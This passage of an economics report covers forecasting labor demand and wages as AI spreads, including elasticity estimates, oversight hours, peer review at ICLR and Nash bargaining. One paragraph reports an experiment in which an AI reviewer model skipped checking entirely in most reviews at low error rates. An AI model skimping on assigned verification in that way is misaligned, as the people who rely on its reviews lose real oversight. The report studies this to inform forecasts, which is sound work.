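where L is what the human researchers could produce alone and α is the share of tasks AI can do. With α at 50 percent, the limit is about 6 times L. At 90 percent it is about 370 times L. A σ well below 1 therefore slows growth much less once few tasks need people.

### How a boom can make automation pay

The usual methods assume that doubling every input doubles output, which would make the best mix of AI and people the same for small and large firms. This assumption often fails for computer vision, AI that interprets images, because a firm has to train a system for its own task before using it.

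*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, 2024) gives the example of a small bakery that could use cameras to spot spoiled ingredients. Suppose each check costs 12 cents in bakers' wages. A camera system costs $20,000 a year to train and maintain, plus 2 cents a check.

| Checks per year | Cost with bakers | Cost with cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $12,000 | $22,000 |
| 200,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| 300,000 | $36,000 | $26,000 |

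At 100,000 checks, the bakers keep the work. If sales triple, the cameras become the cheaper option and the bakers lose the work, even though neither their wages nor the price of AI has changed. So when customers want more at unchanged prices, working hours grow in step with output only if the boom does not push firms past the volume at which AI costs less than workers.

Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, build such fixed costs into a model of computer vision in the US. They ran experiments on how much computing it takes to train vision systems, fitted the model to 2023 adoption, and assumed that computing keeps getting cheaper at the estimated rate. In the model, 23 percent of firms, with 60 percent of employment, use computer vision by 2035. Differences in scale account for about 63 percent of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over people. In the paper's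 March 2026 draft, that share was roughly three quarters, so the exact share depends on details of the model.

In the model, σ starts above 1 and later falls below it, so the labor share falls and then recovers. A likely reason for the change in σ is that cheaper computing at first makes it worthwhile to automate many more tasks, and later mostly lowers the cost of tasks that AI already does. In the March draft, real wages rise throughout and output is about 7 percent higher by 2075. Using a σ estimated during the first decade would wrongly predict a falling labor share in the later period.

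Fixed costs matter less when a supplier trains one model for everyone and charges by use, as the large AI companies do. A bakery that rents such a model pays almost nothing upfront except for setup and testing. It is useful to find out how much a firm in a given sector must spend before it gets its first acceptable output from AI, because if that amount is large, growing sales can themselves trigger automation.

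### Numbers that people mistake for σ

Some studies report how much AI spending or accuracy it takes to replace a given amount of human work. Those numbers are useful, but they don't measure how the mix of inputs responds to a change in price.

#### Three cents of AI for a dollar of freelance work

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used payment records from Ramp, the expense management company where he works. The records show what thousands of firms spent from late 2021 to late 2025 on freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and on the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Stevens kept only firms that bought freelance work in each of the first two quarters of 2022. He grouped them by the share of their spending that went to the marketplaces before ChatGPT appeared, then compared how spending changed in the groups with higher and lower shares.

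The most exposed firms had spent at least 75 percent of their budgets on the marketplaces. By the third quarter of 2025, that share had fallen by 15 percentage points relative to the least exposed firms, while the share spent on AI had risen by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that these firms added 3 cents of AI spending for each dollar they cut from freelance work. He calls this a 20- to 25-fold saving, but 3 cents per dollar would be a 33-fold saving, and dividing the two rounded changes gives about 5 cents per dollar.

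Firms in the next group, which had spent 50 to 75 percent on the marketplaces, added 30 cents of AI for each dollar they cut. That result is statistically significant only in the last quarter of the data. Stevens thinks the true figure probably lies between 3 and 30 cents.

The comparison assumes that spending would have followed the same trend in both groups without ChatGPT. But the most exposed firms spent unusually heavily on freelancers in the last quarter of 2021, so some of the later fall may be a return to normal. Stevens replies that the fall lasted and was much larger than the earlier increase. Grouping firms by a single quarter's spending makes a return to normal more likely, because a firm in the middle of a big freelance project would be placed in the top group and then spend less once the project ended. The records also leave out AI bought from Google or Microsoft and do not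 identify the cost of engineers who set up AI tools, so the full cost of replacing a dollar of freelance work is probably higher than estimated.

Even if the estimate of 3 cents were exact, it would still be a replacement cost, which is the AI spending a firm adds for each dollar of freelance spending it cuts. Suppose a firm cuts its freelance spending from $20,000 to $10,000 at unchanged hourly rates and raises its AI spending from $300 to $600. The extra $300 is 3 cents for each of the 10,000 dollars cut.

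| Fall in the price of AI | AI use | AI use per freelance hour | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times as much | 8 times as much | 3.0 |
| 90% | 20 times as much | 40 times as much | 1.6 |

To estimate σ, Stevens would need the quality-adjusted change in AI's price. He would also need data on firms that already used AI, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. His figure is more useful for estimating what an employer would pay to do without a freelancer, which affects bargaining power.

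#### The share of work time AI saves

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, calculate a "labor substitution ratio" for tasks that computer vision could help with. They measure a task by how much uncertainty someone has to resolve. A radiologist, for example, starts with many possible diagnoses and has to narrow them down to one with acceptable accuracy. The ratio is

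(uncertainty at the start − uncertainty left by the AI) ÷ (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty acceptable at the end)

If a task starts with 4 units of uncertainty and has to end with 0.5, an AI that brings it down to 1.5 has done 2.5 of the 3.5 units of work, or 71 percent. If the visual part takes 60 percent of the radiologist's time on the task, the AI saves about 43 percent of the total time.

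The ratio of 0.71 depends on how accurate an AI the firm buys. It is unrelated to σ, so it does not imply a σ below 1. Li and colleagues assume that AI and people are perfect substitutes in the visual part of a task, which makes σ infinite there.

Their main finding is that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last because it takes more data and computing, so a firm often does best to buy a fairly good AI and leave the hardest cases to people. For firms that build their own systems, automation is cost-effective only for tasks that account for about 11 percent of the wages spent on work exposed to computer vision. The share is much larger when one supplier serves the whole economy. Neither share measures σ, but a forecaster could estimate it by lowering the price of computing in the model and recording how the mix of AI and labor changes.

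### Why σ changes

#### Short run and long run

In its first month with AI, the translation company still has its old contracts, procedures and staff, so it may barely change its mix of people and AI even if the price of AI halves. After two years, it could have reorganized all its work. Bontadini and colleagues argue that estimates from such a transition understate the eventual response, because firms have to invest in new ways of working before they can make full use of AI.

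Improvements in AI can also raise σ. In Narayanan and Pace's (2025) model, more computing makes AI more capable, competition makes it cheaper, and AI and labor become easier to substitute over time. The model assumes these effects, so it gives a reason to expect σ to rise but does not measure a rise. Jerbashian finds that σ between labor and all capital in Europe is below 1 but has been rising, while Lashkari and colleagues project a falling σ for computer vision. σ for AI could follow both patterns, rising while AI learns new kinds of work and falling after firms have automated what they can.

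#### One task and a whole job

Suppose each legal translation needs a draft and a sworn translator's signature. A human draft costs $40. While an AI draft of the same quality costs $50, people write all the drafts. When the AI draft's price drops to $30, the company switches all drafting to AI, and the measured σ for drafting is very large. A further drop from $30 to $3 does not change how the company produces translations, because AI already writes every draft and each translation still needs one signature, so σ measured over that drop is zero.

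Jones and Tonetti call this problem "weak links." When σ across tasks is below 1, the tasks that improve slowly limit the gains from automating the others. Bontadini and colleagues point out that industry-level data cannot separate substitution within tasks from substitution between them. In their simulation, as the price of ICT falls by 10 percent a year, labor's share of costs rises and ICT's share shrinks to nothing within 30 years. They caution that AI could change how firms combine tasks, which might push the elasticities above 1 and reverse the result. For the translation company, this would happen if customers began to accept contracts without a sworn signature.

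A sector forecast needs a σ that includes all these adjustments and customers switching between firms. An estimate for a single task usually overstates the sector's σ when other tasks still need people. An estimate for a single firm can understate it, because firms that use little AI may lose business to firms that use a lot.

#### Cheaper AI and AI that takes over tasks

AI can get cheaper at tasks it already does, or it can learn tasks that only people could do before. People can gain from the first change and lose from the second, even when σ between tasks stays the same. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula for combining tasks, with σ at 0.61. At the start, AI can do half of all tasks, and the available AI can do four times as much work as the staff. Output and pay start at 100, and pay equals the value of one more hour of human work.

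| | Start | AI gets twice as productive | AI can do 75% of tasks | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 119 | 143 | 227 |
| Labor share | 71% | 79% | 29% | 38% |
| Hourly pay | 100 | 133 | 58 | 123 |

Doubling AI's productivity has the same effect as halving its price per unit of work. People become scarcer relative to AI, and their pay rises by a third. If AI instead takes over half of the remaining human tasks, the same number of people have fewer tasks to do, and their pay falls by 42 percent, even though output grows more than it does when AI's productivity doubles.

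In the last column, σ is 0.61, and the labor share has fallen by almost half because AI took over tasks. AI has also become cheaper, so an economist who looked only at prices and income would wrongly conclude that σ is above 1. Their next forecast would then be that cheaper AI alone will lower the labor share further, when in fact the share would rise.

Luduvice and Pinheiro make a similar distinction for the whole US economy. In their model, halving the price of AI raises output by about 1 percent. Doubling the weight of AI in production lowers output by about 1.9 percent, because the economy then relies on an input it has very little of. A firm that understood this result would not choose such a change, so the scenario better describes managers ordering staff to use AI too early than AI learning to do more.

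### A rule for picking a range

A forecaster should first specify which people AI might replace, whether the forecast concerns a task, a job or a sector, and how many years it covers. The ranges below are starting points for choosing an estimate. They are judgments based on the evidence above, because no study has estimated them in this form.

| Forecast | Starting range for σ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
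| A sector where many tasks still need people, over one or two years | 0.5–1.2 | Most estimates for earlier machines and computers lie here |
| Standardized digital work, over about five years | 0.8–2.5 | Firms have time to reorganize, and AI may replace people more easily than earlier machines did |
| One task that AI already does well enough | None | Compare the cost of an acceptable result from AI and from a person |

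The forecaster should next list the tasks AI may take over during the forecast period and estimate their effect on hours separately from σ. Raising σ to cover these tasks and also removing them from the job would count the same loss twice. Where AI has large fixed costs, the forecaster should also check whether sales growth would make automation profitable for typical firms.

Confidence in the range should depend on how closely the evidence matches the forecast. High confidence would require a study of AI and the kind of worker in the forecast, in which the price of AI changed for reasons unrelated to its abilities. No estimate in this section meets that standard. Medium confidence is reasonable if σ falls on the same side of 1 in several studies of similar technology and work. Confidence should be low if the only evidence comes from factory machinery or from 27 observations of AI companies.

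The forecaster then runs the η-versus-σ test at both ends of the range for σ. Suppose that range is 0.8 to 2.5, AI is 40 percent of cost, and its price falls by 10 percent. If η is 1.5, labor demand could do anything from falling 4 percent to rising 2.8 percent, so the forecaster can't tell which direction it will move. If η is 3, labor demand grows by 2 to 8.8 percent, and the forecaster can be fairly confident of growth without knowing σ precisely.

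A usable statement for the translation sector might be "σ is probably between 0.8 and 2.5 over the next five years, with about a one-in-three chance of falling outside that range, as long as contracts still need a sworn translator's signature." If the law on signatures changes, the forecaster needs a new range.

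## Forecasting the demand for human oversight

The η-versus-σ test needs separate estimates of σ for drafting and signing, because AI can write every draft while the law still requires a translator to sign every contract. In the earlier example, where cheaper AI raised output by 6 percent, drafting hours fall by 4 percent if σ between AI and drafting is 2.5. If σ between AI and signing is zero, signing hours rise with output, by 6 percent. The same boom can therefore reduce demand for human execution and increase demand for human oversight, but only while σ for oversight stays low.

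The time people spend checking AI's work is the product of three numbers:

checking hours = outputs to check × share that people check × hours per check

After the translation company adopted AI, the demand for oversight was 2,000 documents × 100% × 0.25 hours, or 500 hours a month. Staff can have more outputs to check than the company delivers. If they order three drafts of every document and read them all, they read 6,000 drafts to deliver 2,000 documents. A forecast of oversight should therefore include the discarded drafts.

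### The need for checking and the demand for checkers

More AI output usually means more errors for someone to catch, but an employer pays only for the checks that save it money. Suppose each check takes a reviewer 15 minutes at $50 an hour, or $12.50, and catches nine in ten serious errors. If 2 percent of AI drafts contain a serious error, and each error that reaches a customer does $1,000 of damage, the average check prevents $18 of damage.

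| Situation | Damage prevented per check | Part the company would have paid | Does the check pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of drafts have a serious error | $18 | $18 | Yes |
| Same error rate, but customers bear half the damage | $18 | $9 | No |
| Error rate falls to 1% | $9 | $9 | No |

In the second situation, checks are still worth more than they cost, but the company has no reason to pay for them. In the third, an individual check is no longer worth its cost, but the total number of errors can keep growing. If a company goes from producing 1,000 documents with a 2 percent error rate to 10,000 with a 1 percent error rate, the number of faulty documents rises from 20 to 100, and the company may employ no reviewers.

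Demand for checking can also disappear suddenly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI model reviewed drafts that AI had written. In almost every review, the model checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the error rate at which checking took as much time as it was expected to save. At a 2 percent error rate, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5 percent, a full check took 27 minutes and was expected to save 30, and the model checked every line in 54 percent of reviews. Human reviewers may be less calculating, but a forecast in which oversight hours decline smoothly as AI improves could miss an abrupt drop.

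Demand for human reviewers depends on an AI tool's design as well as its accuracy. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, found that people had to review all the output of a plain tool because they had no basis for choosing what to skip. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, they could review only 49 percent, and errors stayed within the permitted limit in 17 of 20 configurations. The tool was no more accurate than before, so demand for reviewers can halve even if AI makes just as many mistakes. Having the AI verify its own work cut the share further, to 44 percent, but errors then exceeded the limit.

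The same study warns against estimating review time from the number of errors. Reviewers don't know in advance which outputs are wrong, so they also have to read many correct ones. Estimates that leave this out understate the amount of review by a factor of about 2.7.

### Gan's oversight residual

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, separates the two kinds of work in a simple model. Human labor per unit of output is

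e × s + (1 − e) × r

where e is the share of an occupation's tasks that are execution, s is the human labor that each execution task still needs, and r is the oversight residual, the fraction of oversight labor that stays human however capable AI becomes. Gan's reason for assuming a residual is that people cannot hand over all certification, liability and responsibility for a judgment to a machine.

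Suppose s starts at 1 and r is 0.5. An occupation with 60 percent execution tasks needs 0.6 units of execution labor and 0.2 units of oversight labor, or 0.8 in total. A 10 percent fall in execution labor removes 0.06 units, which is 7.5 percent of the total. An occupation with 40 percent execution tasks needs 0.4 units of execution labor and 0.3 units of oversight labor, or 0.7 in total, and the same 10 percent fall removes 5.7 percent of the total.

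Gan holds output constant. Output would have to grow by 8.1 percent (1 ÷ 0.925 − 1) in the first occupation and by 6.1 percent in the second to keep total hours unchanged. The next table extends the calculation to larger changes.

| Fall in execution labor per unit | Labor per unit, 60% execution | Output growth that offsets it | Labor per unit, 40% execution | Output growth that offsets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
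| 10% | −7.5% | 8.1% | −5.7% | 6.1% |
| 50% | −37.5% | 60% | −28.6% | 40% |
| 100% | −75% | 300% | −57.1% | 133% |

Once AI does all the execution, the remaining human hours depend only on output and r. If AI then took over half of the remaining oversight, r would fall to 0.25, and output in the first occupation would have to reach eight times its original level, instead of four times, to keep hours constant.

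Gan assumes r instead of estimating it, and gives every occupation the same value, although licensing and liability rules differ widely between occupations. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI makes each unit of output harder to oversee. At the translation company, oversight rose from 0.2 to 0.25 hours per document.

### When output grows faster than checking capacity

Training a reviewer can take years, while a firm can buy more AI in an afternoon. Gan therefore treats the amount of human checking as fixed in the short run. The share of output that gets checked is

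m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (κ × G), up to a maximum of 100 percent

where m is the share that software can check mechanically, V is the human checking time available, G is the number of outputs that need checking, and κ (kappa) is the average human checking time that each output adds.

If software checks 20 percent of documents and people can check half of the rest, the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. If the volume doubles, the same people can check only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40 percent. If the volume grows from 1,000 documents to 2,000, the number left unchecked triples from 400 to 1,200.

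The translation company could respond in several ways. The table assumes 15 minutes of human time per check.

| | Software checks | People check | Nobody checks | Human checking hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 1,000 documents | 200 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| 2,000 documents, check a smaller share | 400 | 400 | 1,200 | 100 |
| 2,000 documents, hire more checkers | 400 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| 2,000 documents, automate more checks | 800 | 400 | 800 | 100 |
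| 2,000 documents, automate further and cut staff | 1,200 | 0 | 800 | 0 |

In the last three rows, coverage returns to its original 60 percent, but demand for human checkers doubles in one, stays level in another and falls to zero in the last. Output grows by the same amount in every case, so a forecaster has to predict which response the firm will choose. The choice depends partly on how long the firm has had to adjust. A company whose sales double this month will probably check a smaller share of its output at first, because it can't find trained reviewers quickly, and decide later between hiring and automating.

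#### How far firms can automate checking

AI could take over some oversight tasks. Gan had an AI model score 19,265 descriptions of work tasks from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, for how much execution they involve and how well AI can do them. Checking finished work for spelling, grammar and format scored 10 out of 100 for execution, which makes it mostly oversight, and 90 for AI ability. Reviewing manuscripts for publication scored 82 for AI ability. Observing nurses and visiting patients to make sure they receive proper care, which is also oversight, scored 5.

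These scores measure technical ability, not who may legally sign or who is liable for a mistake. But a forecaster can use them to split oversight into parts. An editor who mostly corrects grammar is exposed to automation in the same way as a translator who writes drafts, while a nursing supervisor is not.

Automated checks can also pass output that fails to do what the customer wanted. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) points out that, in AI-produced research, a passing check certifies the object the software tested, not the author's claim about it, and no procedure can decide in general whether the two match. In one of the paper's trials, the tools proved one reading of an ambiguous claim and refuted the other. At the translation company, software could confirm that every clause and number in a contract has a counterpart in the translation. A person would still have to decide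 whether the translation means what the client's lawyers intended, though this may take far less time than a full review.

### Peer review at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, posts its submissions and reviews online. Gan used these records to compare the volume of output with the amount of checking.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
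| Reviewed submissions | 1,565 | 19,474 |
| Reviews written | 4,764 | 75,859 |
| Reviews per paper | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Average words per review | 404 | 439 |

The number of reviews at ICLR kept pace with submissions as the need for checking rose twelvefold. Conference reviewing is normally unpaid, and from 2025 ICLR required every submission to have an author registered to review, so the rise created a great deal of extra work but almost no demand for paid reviewers.

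The quality of the reviews is harder to judge. Their average length peaked at 507 words in 2022 and then fell, but is still above its 2019 level. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgments fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, mostly by 2023. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an estimate that 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. If that is right, the average paper received about 3.1 reviews with human involvement, instead of 3.9.

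Gan also looked for signs that mechanical checking relieves the pressure. About 12 percent of submissions rest on mathematical proofs, which a reviewer has to judge, and about 52 percent on benchmark results, which someone could in principle check by rerunning the code. If mechanical checking helped, reviews of the benchmark papers should have held up better, but the correlation between a paper's review score and its later citations fell about as much for benchmark papers (from 0.56 to 0.37) as for proof papers (from 0.55 to 0.38). However, recent papers have had little time to collect citations, so comparisons over time are unreliable.

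Gan attributes this to ICLR's reviewers reading both kinds of paper without rerunning the code, so m is close to zero for both. The finding is therefore consistent with the model, but confirming the model's prediction about mechanical checks would require a setting that uses them. ICLR is also a single case, and its growth in submissions, new reviewing rule and experiment with AI feedback for reviewers overlapped.

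### Employment in execution-heavy occupations

If AI replaces execution and leaves oversight to people, occupations that consist mostly of execution should shrink relative to others. Gan's task scores make it possible to look for this in US employment data. The scores correlate at 0.81 with the average ratings four people gave to a sample of 200 tasks, though any two raters differed by an average of 24 points out of 100.

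White-collar occupations with an execution share 10 percentage points higher had about 7 percent less employment growth between 2019 and 2025. But the pattern already existed between 2012 and 2016, long before generative AI, and Gan finds no break after 2022. It also comes mostly from differences between broad groups of occupations, such as office support and management. Within these groups, the gap shrinks to about 1.4 percent and is no longer statistically significant. Average pay rose faster in execution-heavy occupations, which a simple fall in demand for execution would not explain.

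In occupations with both a lot of execution work and a lot of observed AI use, employment fell by an average of 4.6 percent between 2022 and 2025, while it rose in the other groups. But tests found no statistically significant effect of the combination beyond the separate effects of execution work and AI use. AI use was also measured during the same years as the job losses, so the data cannot show which came first.

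In Gan's test of seniority, people aged 22 to 30 in execution-heavy occupations did not lose employment relative to people aged 35 to 64 after 2022. The test could have detected an effect of about 0.8 percentage points, but it covers only people in the labor force and does not observe hiring, so young people who never got a first job in an occupation would not appear in it. Two other predictions remain untested: that the share of output that is checked falls as AI raises volume across occupations, and that the supply of skilled checkers shrinks years after junior work disappears. Gan's model is useful for organizing a forecast, but his data give little reason to expect a boom in oversight jobs.

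### Why checking could become the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case that people who check AI's work will gain from its spread. They compare two costs for each task. In the simple version of their model,

cost to automate = i ÷ K

cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

where i is how hard the task is to automate, K combines computing power with reusable knowledge, w is an expert's wage, t is the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. The delay t can be milliseconds for a programming error that the computer rejects, or years for an investment. It raises the cost of verification even if the expert spends little time checking, because the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known.

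Doubling K halves the cost of automating every task. The cost of verification does not fall in the same way, because people build up experience slowly and AI does not shorten the wait for most real-world results. Firms can therefore automate more and more tasks but cannot afford to check them all. Catalini and colleagues sort tasks by whether AI is cheaper than a person and whether verification costs less than B, the most a firm will pay to verify a task.

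| | Firm can afford to verify | Firm cannot afford to verify |
|---|---|---|
| AI costs less than a person | AI does the work and people verify it | Firms are tempted to use AI without verification |
| A person costs less than AI | People do the work and others can verify it | People do work that is hard to judge |

As AI becomes cheaper, the price of doing a task falls toward the cost of the computing it needs. Customers still want someone to take responsibility for the result, so economic rents (earnings above what is needed to keep an input in use) move to those who can verify and insure the work. Catalini and colleagues expect AI firms to sell guaranteed outcomes instead of software. To do this, a firm needs reliable records of past results and enough capital to pay for failures. They also expect top experts to gather in a few firms with that capital, so the owners of those firms may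 collect much of the rent.

Part of this conclusion follows from how they set up production. Firms combine verification and execution in a bundle:

bundle = (verification)^(1 − α) × (execution)^α

In this form, σ between the two inputs is 1, so verification's share of spending stays at 1 − α however cheap execution gets. If α is 0.6 and verified execution grows tenfold while verification hours stay the same, the bundle grows about fourfold. The value of an hour of verification, measured in units of the bundle, also grows about fourfold. If σ were above 1, verification's share would fall as execution got cheaper.

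The model's second assumption, which matters even more, is that checking counts as execution once it becomes measurable, as when it can be done by running an automated test. Only the checking that AI cannot do still counts as human verification. People therefore always supply the scarce input by definition, but the model cannot be used to forecast how many hours of that work will remain. Catalini and colleagues do not calibrate the model to data, so it gives no estimate of how much verifiers will earn or how long their advantage will last.

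### Why the scarcity may not last

Catalini and colleagues themselves consider this position unstable, for reasons that affect both the demand for verifiers and their supply.

#### Firms may use unchecked output

When verification costs more than B, a firm may still use AI output, unchecked, if it keeps the savings while others bear most of the damage from errors. Buyers often cannot tell verified work from unverified work, so cheaper unchecked output can drive out verified output. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire experts mainly where failure is costly for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defense. Strict liability and compulsory insurance would raise B in other industries and create demand for verifiers.

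Firms may also use AI to check AI output, which gets cheaper as computing does. If the AI that checks the work learned from similar data to the AI that produced it, both are likely to miss the same errors, so a larger share of output can pass checks even as its quality falls. The forecast depends heavily on how often the two systems share errors, but the model includes only an assumption that this is common.

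#### Junior training may shrink

People learn to judge translations partly by writing them. In the simple version of the model, the stock of experience settles at

(hours of real execution + hours of simulated practice) ÷ d

where d is the rate at which experience fades. If AI takes over half of the execution and nobody pays for simulated practice, experience eventually falls by half. At an unchanged wage, the cost of verifying a task doubles. A check that cost $40 then costs $80, and a firm with a budget of $60 stops buying it. So a shortage of experts can reduce the number of checks that firms pay for, even though the need for checks has not changed.

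The size and even the direction of this effect depend on wages. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let pay rise more than in proportion to experience. If doubling experience multiplies pay by 2.8, an expert with half the experience takes twice as long but earns only about 35 percent of the wage, so each check costs about 29 percent less. Data on what checks by senior and junior staff cost, and how many errors each group catches, would help determine the effect's size and direction.

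In Gan's model, the number of senior checkers next year equals those who stay plus the juniors who finish training. Take a profession with 1,000 senior members, in which 3.3 percent leave each year and 33 juniors replace them. If the intake of juniors halves today and training takes ten years, the number of seniors stays at 1,000 for a decade. It then falls toward 500, reaching 750 after about another 21 years. Gan's 3.3 percent is an illustration, not an estimate, but the ten-year delay comes from the length of training. A fall in junior hiring in the 2020s would therefore have little effect on the number of senior checkers before the 2030s. Meanwhile, today's seniors would face less competition from juniors.

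Even if there are enough seniors, less practice could make their judgment worse. Gan regards this as the more distinctive prediction, because any model in which juniors become seniors predicts a fall in the number of seniors. No data can test either prediction yet. Simulated training could prevent both declines, and Catalini and colleagues think AI could make such training much better and cheaper.

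#### Experts' corrections become training data

At the translation company, reviewers correct 2,000 contracts a month, which gives the company 24,000 pairs of drafts and corrections a year. An AI system that learns from them will make fewer of the errors the reviewers used to catch. If its error rate falls from 2 to 1 percent, the $12.50 check in the earlier example no longer pays for itself. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse.

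Reviewers might do better as a group if they withheld their corrections, but each of them gains from accepting the work, since someone else will do it if they refuse. AI that has learned from experienced reviewers makes them easier to replace, while the loss of junior training makes them harder to replace by shrinking the supply. Which effect comes first will vary between professions, depending on how quickly results come in and how completely employers record corrections.

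### How much human input remains at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own systems, so their figures give an early view of what happens to oversight when AI carries out most of the work. Across Google, AI generated 75 percent of new code and developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25 percent in October 2024.

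AI made 91.3 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September 2026, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9 percent of the proposed changes were fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1 percent, people still set the direction, made corrections or rewrote parts of the code.

The 88 percent is a share of changes, not of working time. Suppose engineers used to spend five hours on each change and now spend half an hour on 88 percent of changes and none on the rest. The average human time per change would fall by 91 percent, to about 26 minutes. DeepMind would then need more than eleven times as many changes to keep its engineers equally busy.

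The need for human help can fall quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, completed without human help 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The share that failed or needed a person fell from 77 to 54 percent. Researchers would have had to hand over 43 percent more tasks in October than in March to keep the number of such cases the same. If the share kept falling at that pace, it would halve about every 14 months, though two observations are a weak basis for a trend.

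Longer tasks need more human help. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. But a given amount of work may not need more oversight, since one intervention in a six-hour task may replace several in a series of shorter ones. According to OpenAI, quoted in Fortune (2026), people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy systems. People may keep making those decisions for a long time, but a small number of people can make them.

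Both companies' figures count how often people get involved. A labor forecast also needs to know how long they spend and how that time changes as volume grows. The figures still give a reason to doubt Gan's assumption of a constant residual, at least for work that the law does not reserve for people. A forecaster could start with the current amount of human input per task, reduce it each year, and test how much the forecast depends on the rate of decline.

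### When the law requires human review

*Flow-by-Flow* notes that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems and to be able to monitor them and detect and address anomalies. Such a rule can keep σ near zero for a while because a firm is not allowed to replace the reviewer with software. Whether the rule creates jobs depends on how much human attention the firm must pay for per additional output.

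Suppose the translation company's three sworn translators each have 140 hours a month for signing contracts. At 15 minutes per contract, they can handle 1,680 a month. If AI raises the monthly volume to 10,000, carefully reviewing every contract would take 18 translators. But if the law requires only a signature, the same three people could sign all 10,000 in about two and a half minutes each. The same legal duty could therefore create demand for 3 translators or 18, depending on how carefully they review each contract.

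*Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes a formality when submitters can easily produce more material, reviewing capacity grows slowly, and reviewers or the organizations that use the material are held responsible for errors. If submissions exceed capacity for long, reviewers approve work they have not properly examined. Academic peer review already shows signs of this. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two major computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that AI had probably invented.

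Formal approval can be worse than none because others rely on it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that human sign-off can make an unvalidated result look verified. It concludes that people catch AI errors only if they see the relevant part of the work, trust the system the right amount, and are held to a recorded standard for telling good output from bad.

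A duty to review AI output creates real demand for human reviewers when skipping the work costs the employer more than doing it. Regulators can do this by setting a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer, by inspecting samples of approved work, or by making the employer pay for errors that a proper review would have caught. Reviewers also need the authority to reject output. Without that authority, extra review time has no effect on the output, so employers have a strong reason to cut it.

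*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which people examined AI output more carefully when checking it took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. Tools that display the evidence for each output may therefore make legal review more careful while reducing the hours it takes.

Forecasters can often tell which kind of duty they are dealing with from records of the minutes spent per case, the share of cases that reviewers reject or change, whether anyone tests reviewers with planted errors, and who has covered the losses from past mistakes. If volume has grown tenfold while the number of reviewers and the rejection rate have barely moved, the duty is probably a formality, and further growth in output will create few jobs. In that case, a forecast for the sworn translators should stay close to three positions, unless regulators start to inspect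 what the translators sign.

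## Converting labor demand into bargaining power

If regulators began to inspect what the translation company's sworn translators sign, the company might need 18 of them instead of three. Each translator could then have less power than before, even though there would be more jobs. If one quit, the company would lose less than 6 percent of its signing capacity instead of a third, and the others could cover for a while. A forecast of bargaining power therefore has to start from each side's outside option, not from the number of jobs.

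### Nash bargaining

Economists often model pay negotiations with Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash. Let V be the value of a task to the firm, w the wage, b the worker's outside option, and f what the firm would earn from the task without her, after paying for AI or another substitute. If they agree, the worker gains w − b and the firm gains V − w − f. The Nash wage is the one that makes

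(w − b)^β × (V − w − f)^(1 − β)

as large as possible. β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strong the worker's side is in the negotiation. Solving for w gives

w = b + β × (V − b − f)

The part in brackets is the surplus, the total that both sides gain by agreeing. The worker gets her outside option plus a share β of the surplus.

Suppose a worker does a task worth 100 to a firm, has an outside option worth 30, and splits the surplus equally with the firm. If the firm gets nothing without her, the surplus is 70 and her wage is 65. If the firm could get 60 by using AI instead, the surplus is only 10 and her wage is 35, even though she is just as skilled as before.

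Doubling the number of tasks changes neither wage, because each task is still worth 100 and each side's alternative is the same. Total pay can therefore rise while every worker's pay falls. A hundred tasks at a wage of 65 cost the firm 6,500. If better AI then lowers the wage to 35 and the number of tasks doubles, the firm pays 7,000. Employment doubles and payroll grows by 8 percent, but each worker earns 46 percent less.

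A boom raises the wage if it changes one of the numbers in the formula, most likely the worker's outside option, b. If rival firms compete for the same workers and b rises from 30 to 50, the wage rises from 65 to 75 when the firm has no substitute. If the firm could get 60 from AI instead, it will pay a worker at most 40, so competition for workers can add at most 5 to the wage of 35. A chip shortage could also add 5 to that wage if it makes AI 10 more expensive per task, because f would fall to 50.

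#### One worker or all of them

*There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) uses Nash bargaining to compare individual and collective pay talks. If collective talks fail in this model, the firm loses its entire workforce and has to rehire it in the next period. In a weak labor market, where many people compete for each vacancy, workers' bargaining power falls even if laws and unions don't change.

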